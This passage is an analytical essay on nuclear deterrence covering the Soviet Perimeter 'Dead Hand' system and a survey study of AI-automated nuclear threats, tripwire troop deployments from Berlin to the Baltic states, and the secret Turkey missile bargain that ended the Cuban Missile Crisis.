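2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
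3. If it detects one, it checks whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still work. If they do, and no further signs of attack appear for a time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, it transfers the authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the usual chain of command.
5. If the people in the bunker decide to launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos and radio coded orders to the nuclear missiles that have survived.

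The last step has the best evidence. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper article by a former American missile launch officer, describes a Soviet exercise on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message that contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles and allowed the station to act without further orders. The station then sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, that rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both missiles. Blair wrote that in a real war, missiles would fire this way without any action by their own crews.

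The exercise showed that the relay worked, but not how the station would determine that a war had begun. Writers rely on former Soviet officers and officials for that, and their accounts differ. Blair put the radio bunker 40 miles south of Moscow. Beudot's history essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which relies heavily on a book by the journalist David Hoffman, puts it in the Ural Mountains with three officers on duty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson, describes a single man with a launch button. There may have been more than one bunker. None of these accounts specifies how many explosions the sensors would have to detect. The number matters because a single stray warhead that destroyed Moscow might produce both an explosion and silence from the General Staff.

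### Did people or machines decide?

The most important disagreement is over the role of the people in the bunker. In 1993 Blair called Perimeter a doomsday machine that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack killed the top commanders. In his account, a small team had to be present, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter had never been a truly autonomous device. He said that if there were explosions and all communications failed, the people in the bunker "can" launch, and he stressed that word. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) quotes Hoffman calling these officers "the so-called human firewall".

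The nickname Dead Hand has added to the confusion. Thompson uses it for Perimeter, while Hoffman uses it for a different design, in which computers would have controlled the whole counterattack. Hoffman says the Soviet Union considered and rejected that design. Yarynich likewise said that Soviet engineers had designed several fully automatic systems before 1985 and that the high command had turned them all down. Neither Hoffman nor Yarynich gives the commanders' reasons, but their refusal fits the claim in Reiter's *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025) that states do not let computers start wars. Reiter treats Perimeter as only an alleged exception.

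If Yarynich is right, Reiter is right about the final decision, but the designers automated much of the process around it. Sensors and a test of the communication links replaced human judgement about whether an attack had destroyed the leadership, and the command rockets removed the real chance that missile crews would refuse to launch. Beudot writes, citing Hoffman, that many Soviet officers who received launch orders in exercises called headquarters to check them. When Soviet forces once went on high alert by accident, all but one officer did nothing or called to confirm. The crew in the bunker could not check with headquarters, because Perimeter passed the decision to them only when headquarters did not answer.

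Nobody knows whether the officers in the Perimeter bunker would have launched. Thompson suggested that any soldier alone in a bunker with a checklist and evidence that the enemy had just destroyed his homeland would launch. Yarynich replied that he could not say whether he himself would. Beudot quotes his view that officers might refuse because there would be no point once half the globe was gone.

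Leaving open whether the crew would launch weakens deterrence only slightly. When even a tiny chance of retaliation is enough to stop an attacker, a crew that would refuse half the time deters almost as well as a machine that never refuses. If the crew is as likely to refuse after a false reading as after a real attack, it also halves the risk that faulty sensors lead to a launch. A government that wants only to deter an attack on its own territory therefore has good reason to keep a person in the bunker.

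The United States relied more on people. Blair wrote that American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are much like Perimeter's. From 1961 to 1990 the United States also kept an aircraft in the air at all times whose crew could order a launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. According to Thompson, the country also built command rockets and explosion sensors, but never combined them into one system for fear of an accident.

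### Why keep it secret?

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, although Washington had told Moscow about its airborne command posts so that they would deter an attack. Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in Ronald Reagan's government knew of Perimeter, and George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, had never heard of it. The Soviet military did not even inform Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator. This looks like the mistake in *Dr. Strangelove*, where a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because it has not been announced.

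Thompson and Hoffman both report that Soviet officials feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system. Thompson thinks another reason mattered more. According to Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, the people Perimeter had to influence were in Moscow. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" by assuring them there would be revenge whatever happened.

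Suppose radar reports incoming missiles, and the Soviet leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the report is true. If he fires and the report is false, he has started a nuclear war, but if he waits and it is true, he may die without having retaliated. He can instead switch Perimeter on and wait. If the report is false, nothing explodes and the system stands down, and if it is true, the officers in the bunker can retaliate. The system would also act on better evidence, because an explosion on one's own territory is much easier to confirm than a distant launch.

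Unlike Kahn's machine, Perimeter could have reduced the danger of war even in secret, by making Soviet leaders less likely to start one by mistake. Blair came to accept much of this argument. In 1993 he stressed the risk that the system would launch weapons by accident, which he said clearly grew in a crisis. In 2009 he told ABC News that Perimeter had made Soviet leaders less likely to launch on a false warning and, in a sense, had "made everyone safer". He still wanted both countries to stop planning to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the missiles land.

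There are reasons to be cautious about the designers' explanation. Yarynich was defending a system he had helped to build. The 1974 decree came nine years before the Pershings, so those missiles cannot be why the project began, although they may have made it seem more urgent. Perimeter also did nothing to protect Soviet missiles. Its rockets could give orders only to those that survived, so a leader who expected to lose most of his missiles in their silos still had a reason to fire early. Blair and Beudot say that Russia kept the option of launching on warning long after Perimeter entered service.

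The Soviets presumably kept the system secret because they feared the Americans would disable it. If its main purpose was to reassure the Kremlin, secrecy did little harm, because the system could do that without the Americans knowing. But that purpose also does not explain the secrecy by itself, since telling Washington would not have made Soviet leaders any less calm.

Yarynich thought Russia should publicise Perimeter so that it could deter future enemies as well, and Russian officials have since spoken of it more openly. In December 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines into position.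 Medvedev's remark reveals little about the system's condition. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, mentions unconfirmed media claims that Perimeter now uses artificial intelligence.

### Testing an automated threat

Perimeter would respond to a nuclear attack on the homeland, and a threat to retaliate for such an attack is fairly believable even without automation. Automation should make more difference to a threat that a leader would be reluctant to carry out, such as one to use nuclear weapons first over someone else's territory. Another article in War on the Rocks imagined Russia invading Estonia or Poland and threatening nuclear war if NATO intervened.

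No government is known to have automated a threat of this kind, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) used three British surveys to test one in *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of their 2025 study. Participants read that Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia in 2030. Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, artificial intelligence would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. All participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and those given the automated version also read that the system was on.

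Each person in the two surveys of the public read only one of these versions. The members of parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were so few of them. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat under Putin's control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
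| Did they think Russia was more likely to carry out the threat? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Were they less willing to defy it? | Yes; 20% strongly opposed doing so, against 10.9% | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes; support for doing so was about 9 points lower |
| Did they think an accidental launch was more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

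The first survey explicitly stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later two omitted this because a real system might include an override. In those surveys, the effect on the public's willingness to defy the threat became too small to distinguish from chance.

The results for MPs are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to work by making the threat more believable. The MPs found the automated threat no more believable, but fewer of them wanted to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs might have found it easier to justify backing down to voters by pointing to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. Both ideas are plausible, but the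 survey didn't test either. The 9-point difference also amounts to only about ten people.

An earlier draft by Schwartz and Horowitz includes a vaguer warning that does not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, replacing it with an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control moved MPs 0.39 points towards giving way. Automating the threat moved them another 0.18 points. For these MPs, making the threat explicit had about twice the effect of handing it to a computer.

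Even after the automated threat, between 42 and 47 per cent of people in each of the first survey's two versions still supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia. The scenario also removed the biggest practical obstacle to an automated threat by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system was on could weaken the threat. Their surveys give some evidence that a proven automated threat would frighten people more, but little evidence about whether a state could prove that it had made one.

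### An American Dead Hand, and promises of human control

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the American command system dates from a time when missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, leaving leaders enough time to respond. They concluded that, because Russian and Chinese modernisation was shortening that time, the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

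Perimeter dealt with the same shortage of time by allowing leaders to wait until bombs had exploded. An American system that acted on warning of an attack would have no one like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false report of American missiles in 1983. A system that waited for explosions would avoid most false alarms, but the United States already has submarines that could retaliate after an attack. The difficulty would be getting an order to them if the leaders were dead, and solving that does not require a computer to decide on war.

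Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including those who see benefits in AI for early warning, think it very risky to remove people from decisions about nuclear use. There is almost no data on nuclear war to train such a system on, and enemies might hack it. People also tend to trust a computer's conclusions too much, and those conclusions may only reflect what its owners already believe. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions, so its estimates were biased.

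According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, Britain, France and China have all made some public commitment to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. At their last meeting, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Promises like these would rule out the fully automatic designs that the Soviet high command rejected, but they might not rule out Perimeter. If Yarynich described it accurately, a human being makes the final decision, so Russia could make the same promise without changing the system. That person might be a junior officer whose only evidence that the war has started comes from a machine. A stricter promise would have to specify who may decide and what that person must be able to check. Other governments would find it difficult to verify because they would need to inspect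 some of the most secret equipment a state owns.

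## Do small forces abroad bind the state that sends them?

Many governments have stationed soldiers abroad where an attacker would have to kill them. Strategists call such a unit a tripwire force if it is too small to win but an attack on it is expected to draw its own country into the war. The government that sends it keeps the legal right to stay out, but it commits itself by relying on the soldiers' deaths to make staying out very damaging politically.

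### How the wire is supposed to work

A tripwire deters only if an attack would set off a series of events and the attacker expects it to. Each step can fail.

| What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The attack kills some of the soldiers. | The attacker goes around them, or advances in steps too small to involve them. |
| Their deaths lead the public at home to demand a response. | The public wants to bring the survivors home. |
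| The leader goes to war. | The leader plays the deaths down, or decides that driving the attacker out would cost too much. |
| The attacker foresees all this and stays at home. | The attacker thinks the other side will flinch, or expects to finish before help arrives. |

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States would fight for an ally that hosts no American troops, and that a few hundred soldiers would raise it to 40 per cent. The attacker gains 1 if nobody intervenes. If it would lose 2 in a war with the United States, it should hold back when the chance of war is above a third, so the soldiers deter it. If it expects to seize the territory quickly and defend it well, it may lose only 1. The threshold is then a half, and the soldiers are not enough to deter it. A nuclear war would be so much worse that a 20 per cent chance would deter the attacker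 without any soldiers.

### The garrison in West Berlin

The best-known tripwire was the Western garrison in West Berlin, a city surrounded by East German territory. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling asked what 7,000 American or 12,000 Allied troops could do there, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought this small force was holding back the entire Red Army because the American government's pride and reputation were at stake, so the troops' deaths would guarantee that the fighting could not stop there. He also thought the city was too small for anyone to overlook a minor encroachment, which made salami tactics difficult.

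Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, reply that archives opened since Schelling wrote indicate that Moscow did not intend to invade West Berlin in either the 1948–49 or the 1958–61 crisis. East German and Soviet officials discussed the flow of refugees, recognition of East Germany and ways of closing access to the city. In June 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said privately that it was not worth pushing the West to the wall.

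This removes the best evidence for tripwires, but it doesn't show that the garrison had no effect. If Soviet leaders took it for granted that attacking American soldiers meant war with the United States, they had little reason to discuss an attack. The garrison did not stop them from blockading West Berlin in 1948 or East Germany from closing the border in 1961, but neither required killing Western soldiers.

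Reiter adds in *Untied Hands* that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe to bind themselves. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American officials saw that soldiers' deaths might draw them into a war they did not want, and they took steps to make such deaths and any escalation less likely. This is strong evidence of what the presidents intended. It also partly supports Schelling, because officials who feared that the deaths would force them into war believed in the tripwire themselves. A garrison can bind a government that did not intend to be bound, and Soviet leaders could reasonably have expected the American garrisons to have that effect.

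### Korea and the quick victory

Poast and Reiter's main case is Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000 and estimated the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused. By September, after American withdrawals, the North Koreans put the number of American troops at between 500 and 2,400. American officials described the remaining troops as a tripwire.

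Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950 but insisted that it be quick, so that the Americans would not have time "to come to their senses". North Korea attacked on 25 June, and when early reports of American casualties reached Stalin, he urged Kim to hurry. Poast and Reiter conclude that the prospect of killing Americans did not deter him, whereas a force large enough to slow the invasion had deterred him earlier. They argue that troops deter by shifting the local balance of power, which makes a fait accompli (a conquest completed before reinforcements can arrive) less likely to succeed.

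Stalin's insistence on speed supports them, since he seems to have thought that the United States might intervene but would be too late. But removing almost 20,000 soldiers also suggested that Washington cared less about South Korea, so the effect of the lost fighting power cannot be separated from that of the lost credibility. The withdrawal was also not the only change, since the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and the Communists had won the civil war in China. The United States did intervene within days, which is the response a tripwire is supposed to guarantee, but Stalin had bet on winning before the intervention could stop him.

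German planning before 1914 fits the argument about the local balance. Schlieffen wrote in 1912 that Germany's march through Belgium would certainly succeed against the Belgian army alone but would be very difficult if the British army was there too. Britain had no troops in Belgium. A large British garrison might have deterred Germany, but Belgium's neutrality was an obstacle to stationing one.

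Poast and Reiter also question whether troop deaths lead to war. After attacks killed American troops in Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993, the United States withdrew. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, and Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Lebanon and Somalia were peacekeeping missions in which the United States had fairly little at stake, so they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to an invasion of a treaty ally.

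Attackers have also made the opposite mistake. Poast and Reiter point out that Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all wrongly expected American or British voters to prefer peace to a long fight. Argentina's case doesn't fit either side of the debate well. A small garrison of British marines did not deter it from invading the Falkland Islands, but Britain sent a fleet even though Argentine troops had overrun the garrison without killing any of the marines.

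### Evidence that troops on the spot do deter

In his doctoral dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), Slack argues that small forces can deter because nationalism makes it hard for any state to abandon its soldiers, and every government understands this about the others. His theory requires that the defender can send a second wave of troops after the war begins and that the attacker is planning a conventional war. A tripwire does little against smaller acts of violence or pressure that do not involve the force. His first condition is close to Poast and Reiter's view, since a second wave that arrives too late is no use. They disagree over whether the small force itself has to delay the attacker.

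Statistical studies of such effects across many countries contradict each other in one important respect. In the draft paper *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) followed 45 American allies year by year from 1950. For each ally, they calculated the share of its rivals that began a militarised dispute that year, which could be anything from a show of force to a war. They compared this share with how fast American spending on troops in that ally was growing relative to overall spending.

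Rivals challenged an ally less often when American spending on troops there grew faster. The effect is small for ordinary changes. When growth was 100 percentage points faster, the odds of a challenge were about 9 per cent lower. The predicted rate of challenges falls from 25 to 9 per cent only when growth goes from 100 points slower than the baseline to 1,200 points faster. Spending on troops stationed near an ally but outside it had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. As it rose from the lowest to the highest levels shown, the predicted rate of challenges rose from 13 to 65 per cent. Gartzke and Kagotani think nearby forces leave rivals unsure which allies Washington would defend.

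Even so, they think troops deter as a sunk cost rather than as a tripwire. Money spent in one country cannot be spent in another, so it shows which allies matter most. A force that deters this way leaves the government as free as before to stay out of a war.

*Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues 2020), a RAND study for the US Army, found that heavy ground forces, such as armoured units, were associated with fewer conflicts when the United States stationed them in the region of the ally it meant to protect. It found little or no evidence that air and naval forces deterred adversaries. Light ground forces inside the ally's borders, which come closest to a tripwire, were associated with more militarised disputes, though not with more wars. That last result depends heavily on Japan. It is also roughly what Slack's theory predicts, since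 rivals who dare not invade may challenge the ally in smaller ways.

One study measures the growth of spending and the other measures the number and type of forces, which may explain why they disagree about nearby troops. Governments also send soldiers where they expect trouble, which is a problem for both studies. Gartzke and Kagotani checked for this and found no sign of it.

The RAND team also examined about two dozen crises in which the United States rushed in forces. Only a little more than a quarter of these escalated to major clashes or war, compared with roughly two thirds of all crises, and none did when the United States sent ground troops. But the allies were no more likely to get what they wanted. The United States could usually send ground troops only where it already had bases, so these allies may have been safer to begin with. Frederick and colleagues conclude that in the Berlin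 crisis of 1961, reinforcing the garrison and planning a larger force in Europe helped convince Moscow that Washington was committed. The garrison Schelling described may therefore have mattered most while it was being reinforced.

### Would the public demand revenge?

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward used survey experiments to test the link between soldiers abroad and public anger. In one, described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), they recruited 1,200 Americans online and showed them five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, varying 15 features at random. The table gives the approximate effect of some of these features on support for American intervention.

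| Feature of the scenario | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops in the country, rather than none | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of American troops, rather than none | +3 |
| An alliance treaty | +5 |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | +5 |
| Even odds of success, rather than near certainty | −6 |
| Probable failure, rather than near-certain success | −15 |
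| Several thousand American casualties expected, rather than several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 American casualties expected | −17 |

Deploying tens of thousands of soldiers changed opinion no more than deploying a few thousand, and the prospect of a costly war changed it far more than either. These scenarios did not include attacks on the troops. Musgrave and Ward added attacks in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), an early version that had not been peer-reviewed. Support for escalation rose only modestly, and the pattern looked more like a desire for revenge than a concern for reputation. Their published article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), describes the effect as at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

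Other experiments find that deaths increase the political penalty for an empty threat. In Tomz's research, people disapproved more of a president who failed to carry out a threat if 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. That disapproval is not the same as wanting a war. During the war in Afghanistan, soldiers' deaths increased public demand for withdrawal in the countries that had sent them, though a public tired of a long war may react differently from one facing a sudden attack.

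A survey also cannot reproduce the effect of a week of televised funerals. More importantly, a tripwire deters by shaping the attacker's beliefs, but all these studies surveyed the defender's public. A leading Chinese admiral said in 2018 that the United States fears casualties most. An attacker who believes that will see a small garrison as a weakness.

A president might have the public's support even without the soldiers' deaths. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Prioritize Using US Troops Defensively* reports a survey in which 62 per cent favoured using American troops if Russia invaded an ally like Poland, and 55 per cent if it invaded Latvia, Lithuania or Estonia.

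### The Baltic battlegroups

In 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO decided to put a multinational battlegroup of roughly 1,000 soldiers in each of the three Baltic states and in Poland. Britain leads the one in Estonia, Canada the one in Latvia and Germany the one in Lithuania. Nobody expected these battlegroups to stop an invasion. In a RAND war game published that year, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga in about 60 hours.

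After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO added battlegroups in Slovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria and agreed to enlarge the existing ones to brigades of several thousand where necessary. Germany is building up a permanent brigade of about 5,000 people in Lithuania, and Canada leads a multinational brigade in Latvia. Britain keeps most of the brigade assigned to Estonia at home. The alliance has moved some way toward the kind of force Poast and Reiter recommend, one that can slow an attack, and has gone furthest in Lithuania.

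An attack on the Baltic states would kill British, Canadian and German soldiers before it killed many Americans. If tripwire forces bind the states that send them, these forces bind Britain, Canada and Germany, and of the three only Britain has nuclear weapons. The American commitment depends more on the troops the United States keeps elsewhere in Europe, and their number has been falling.

El Cronista's *US troops are leaving Germany as Donald Trump meets Vladimir Putin* reports that the number of US troops in Europe peaked at just over 100,000 in 2022 and stood at about 78,000 on 30 September 2026. Much of the decline came from ending two rotating brigade missions. In May the Pentagon announced that about 5,000 troops would leave Germany, and Fakti's *US to reduce troop numbers in Europe by less than announced* reports that it also ended the deployment of an armoured brigade of around 4,000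 to Poland. That brigade makes up much of the announced cut.

Congress has tried to make further withdrawals harder. Under the annual defence law for 2026, the number of US troops in Europe cannot stay below 76,000 for more than 45 days unless the defence secretary and the commander in Europe each assess the move, the government consults the allies, and 60 days pass after Congress receives the assessments. The law constrains the president only loosely, since a president who is willing to wait can still withdraw the troops.

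In June Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered a six-month review of the remaining forces. European governments feared a cut of 25,000 troops, but by mid-November The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reported that about 5,000 was more likely. Countries near Russia may gain troops. According to Știrile ProTV's *SUA și-ar putea reduce prezența militară în Europa*, Poland's defence minister said that the Pentagon had agreed to a permanent American base there, but the White House still had to confirm it.

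Late that month there were reports that three Russian missiles had exploded on Polish territory. Trump and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, responded with a joint statement urging Russia not to widen the war in Ukraine. A day later, Anews' *Pentagon delays review of US military presence in Europe until 2027* (2026) cited a Polish report that the Pentagon had postponed the review. The department said only that the work was continuing, according to Roderick-Fitch, in *Pentagon Mum On European Troop Review Timeline As Spain Ousts Socialist PM*. Estonia has said that an American reduction would pose no critical risk because its defence plans had long allowed for one, though a government in its position would have reason to say so publicly whether or not it was true.

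## What ended the Cuban Missile Crisis: the threat or the trade?

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Within two weeks the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to withdraw them. For about 25 years most Americans believed that John F. Kennedy's threats alone had made Khrushchev back down. But Kennedy had also secretly promised to remove American nuclear missiles from Turkey, and historians still disagree about how much that promise mattered.

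| Date in 1962 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September | Kennedy warns that Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba would raise "the gravest issues". |
| 13 September | He repeats the warning at a press conference. |
| 4 October | The first Soviet nuclear warheads reach Cuba. |
| 14 October | An American U-2 spy plane photographs the missile sites. |
| 16 October | Kennedy learns of the missiles and begins a week of secret meetings with his advisers. |
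| 22 October | He announces a naval blockade of Cuba on television and demands that the missiles go. |
| 24 October | The blockade takes effect. Soviet ships carrying weapons stop or turn back. |
| 26 October | Khrushchev hints in a letter that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. |
| 27 October | Khrushchev publicly adds a demand about the missiles in Turkey. A Soviet missile brings down a U-2 over Cuba and kills the pilot. |
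| 28 October | Khrushchev announces that he will withdraw the missiles. |

### A pledge that came too late

Kennedy intended his September warnings as deterrence. An article in The New York Review of Books quotes his promise that if Cuba became a major offensive base for the Soviet Union, "this country will do whatever must be done to protect its own security".

By then Khrushchev had already begun the deployment. *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) draws on Soviet party records and on military papers that Russia's defence ministry declassified in May 2022. It describes how the commander of the Soviet missile forces went to Cuba in the spring of 1962, disguised as an agricultural expert, and offered the missiles to Fidel Castro. By September, Soviet ships were carrying troops and weapons to the island. Kennedy's public pledge came too late to prevent the deployment, but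 it made the missiles harder for him to accept.

On 16 October, in a meeting he was secretly recording, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said the month before that he did not care about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Since he had said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told them that the missiles were more a domestic political problem than a military one. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) puts the American lead in nuclear weapons at 17 to 1. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, recalled in 1987 that the president had drawn his line where he thought the Soviets would not go. If Kennedy had known that they were sending 40 missiles, Sorensen said, he might have drawn it at 100 missiles.

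The Soviet papers also make it hard to see the deployment as a calculated test of Kennedy's resolve. Khrushchev expected to finish the work before the Americans noticed. The commander he had sent told him that palm trees would hide the missiles, but a Soviet general who surveyed the sites in July found the trees 40 to 50 feet apart. The general's warning apparently never reached Khrushchev. The Wilson Center, which published translations of more than 30 of the military documents, describes troops complaining of corroded equipment and generators that failed in the heat.

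### Leaving the next move to Khrushchev

Kennedy considered bombing the missile sites. A memorandum from the first days of the crisis, which the State Department later published, proposed giving Moscow and Havana 24 hours to begin dismantling them. Its writer expected any American action to kill Soviets and provoke retaliation against American bases abroad, and he feared a "Pearl Harbor indictment" if the United States struck without warning.

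An air strike would have left Khrushchev to choose between retaliating and accepting the loss of his soldiers. The blockade required him to decide before anyone was hurt. He could turn his ships round, or keep them going and force the American navy to stop them. In Schelling's terms, Khrushchev now had the last clear chance to avoid a collision.

Khrushchev avoided a confrontation at sea. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other had blinked, but the journalist Michael Dobbs later established that the Soviet ships had stopped or turned back hours before the supposed confrontation. The blockade could only keep out weapons that had not yet arrived. On 25 October the State Department's head of intelligence gave Rusk a note titled *Soviets Continue to Seek Abandonment of Quarantine While Missiles Stay* (Hilsman, 1962). The blockade had worked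 as deterrence, but getting the missiles out required compellence, and for that Kennedy still needed a deadline or an offer.

### The evening of 27 October

By Saturday 27 October the Soviet missiles in Cuba were close to operational, and Khrushchev had sent a second letter demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Many of Kennedy's advisers wanted to ignore the new demand. Kennedy was less sure, and told them that to most people it would look like "a very fair trade". He decided to accept the terms of the first letter publicly and to deal with Turkey in private.

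At 7.45 that evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone at the Justice Department. Dobrynin reported the meeting to Moscow the same night (*Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, 1962), and Robert Kennedy wrote his own account three days later (*Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, 1962). A third account appeared in Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), published after his death.

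| | Dobrynin's cable | Robert Kennedy's memorandum | *Thirteen Days* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline** | An answer on Sunday, "if possible" | A commitment "by at least tomorrow"; American decisions within 12 or possibly 24 hours | An answer the next day |
| **Ultimatum?** | "a request, and not an ultimatum" | Not an ultimatum, "just a statement of fact" | Not an ultimatum but a statement of fact |
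| **If Moscow refused** | The United States might, in the extreme case, bomb the bases; Moscow would respond in Europe and millions would die | The United States would remove the bases itself; there would be dead Americans and dead Russians | The same |
| **Missiles in Turkey** | No insurmountable difficulty; removal would take four to five months | No deal of any kind | No deal, but the missiles would be gone soon after the crisis |
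| **Secrecy** | The president could say nothing publicly; only two or three others in Washington knew | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In one sentence of the memorandum, Robert Kennedy mentioned "four or five months" and said he was sure these matters could be resolved. Someone crossed that sentence out by hand.

Both records contain a demand, a time limit and a penalty, which together make an ultimatum. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein call the message a "de facto ultimatum" in a commentary that the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published with the cable and the passage from *Thirteen Days*. The memorandum is much blunter than the cable. But the cable went to Moscow, so it is the better guide to what Khrushchev knew, whichever record is closer to the words spoken.

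Khrushchev's memoirs, which he dictated from memory, give a more dramatic version in which Robert Kennedy feared that the American military might overthrow his brother. Rusk dismissed this account. In the cable, Robert Kennedy mentions only unreasonable people, among the generals and elsewhere, who were "itching for a fight".

### The promise about Turkey

The United States had 15 obsolete Jupiter missiles in Turkey. President Kennedy wanted to remove them anyway, but NATO had formally approved the deployment. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that a unilateral announcement of their withdrawal now would damage America's position as NATO's leader and tear the alliance apart.

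According to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, nine people knew of the message. They agreed that if Moscow ever referred to it, the assurance would be void. Khrushchev tried to get the arrangement on paper by sending the president an unsigned letter about it, which Dobrynin brought to Robert Kennedy on 29 October. Robert Kennedy returned it the next day, preferring to keep the matter oral. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), the ambassador reports that Robert Kennedy confirmed an "understanding" on Turkey that nobody was to link publicly to Cuba. In a memorandum of the same date, 30 October, Robert Kennedy insisted that there had been no deal.

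Khrushchev had to withdraw his missiles at once in return for a promise that the United States would remove its Jupiters from Turkey months later. He had no document recording that promise, so the exchange depended on trust, which was scarce. The *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962) reports that Robert Kennedy accused the Russians of duplicity to Dobrynin's face at a meeting on 23 October. Moscow did have some protection, because it could embarrass President Kennedy by revealing the promise if he broke it. He kept it, and Atomic Archive's *Documents of the Cuban Missile Crisis* dates the quiet removal of the Jupiters to the spring of 1963.

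At a 1989 conference in Moscow, Dobrynin complained that *Thirteen Days* did not make the bargain clear. Sorensen then admitted that he had edited the book. He said that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the Turkish missiles were part of the deal, and that he had cut this because the arrangement was still secret.

### Rusk's fallback

Two years earlier, in a letter to a conference of scholars and former officials, Rusk had also revealed that on the evening of 27 October Kennedy had prepared for a refusal from Khrushchev. Rusk telephoned Andrew Cordier, a former senior United Nations official then at Columbia University, and dictated a statement proposing the removal of both the Jupiters and the missiles in Cuba. If Rusk gave a further signal, Cordier was to give the statement to U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, who could issue it as his own. Kennedy could then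 have accepted a trade from the United Nations that he would not publicly accept from Khrushchev. Khrushchev agreed the next morning, and Rusk never sent the signal.

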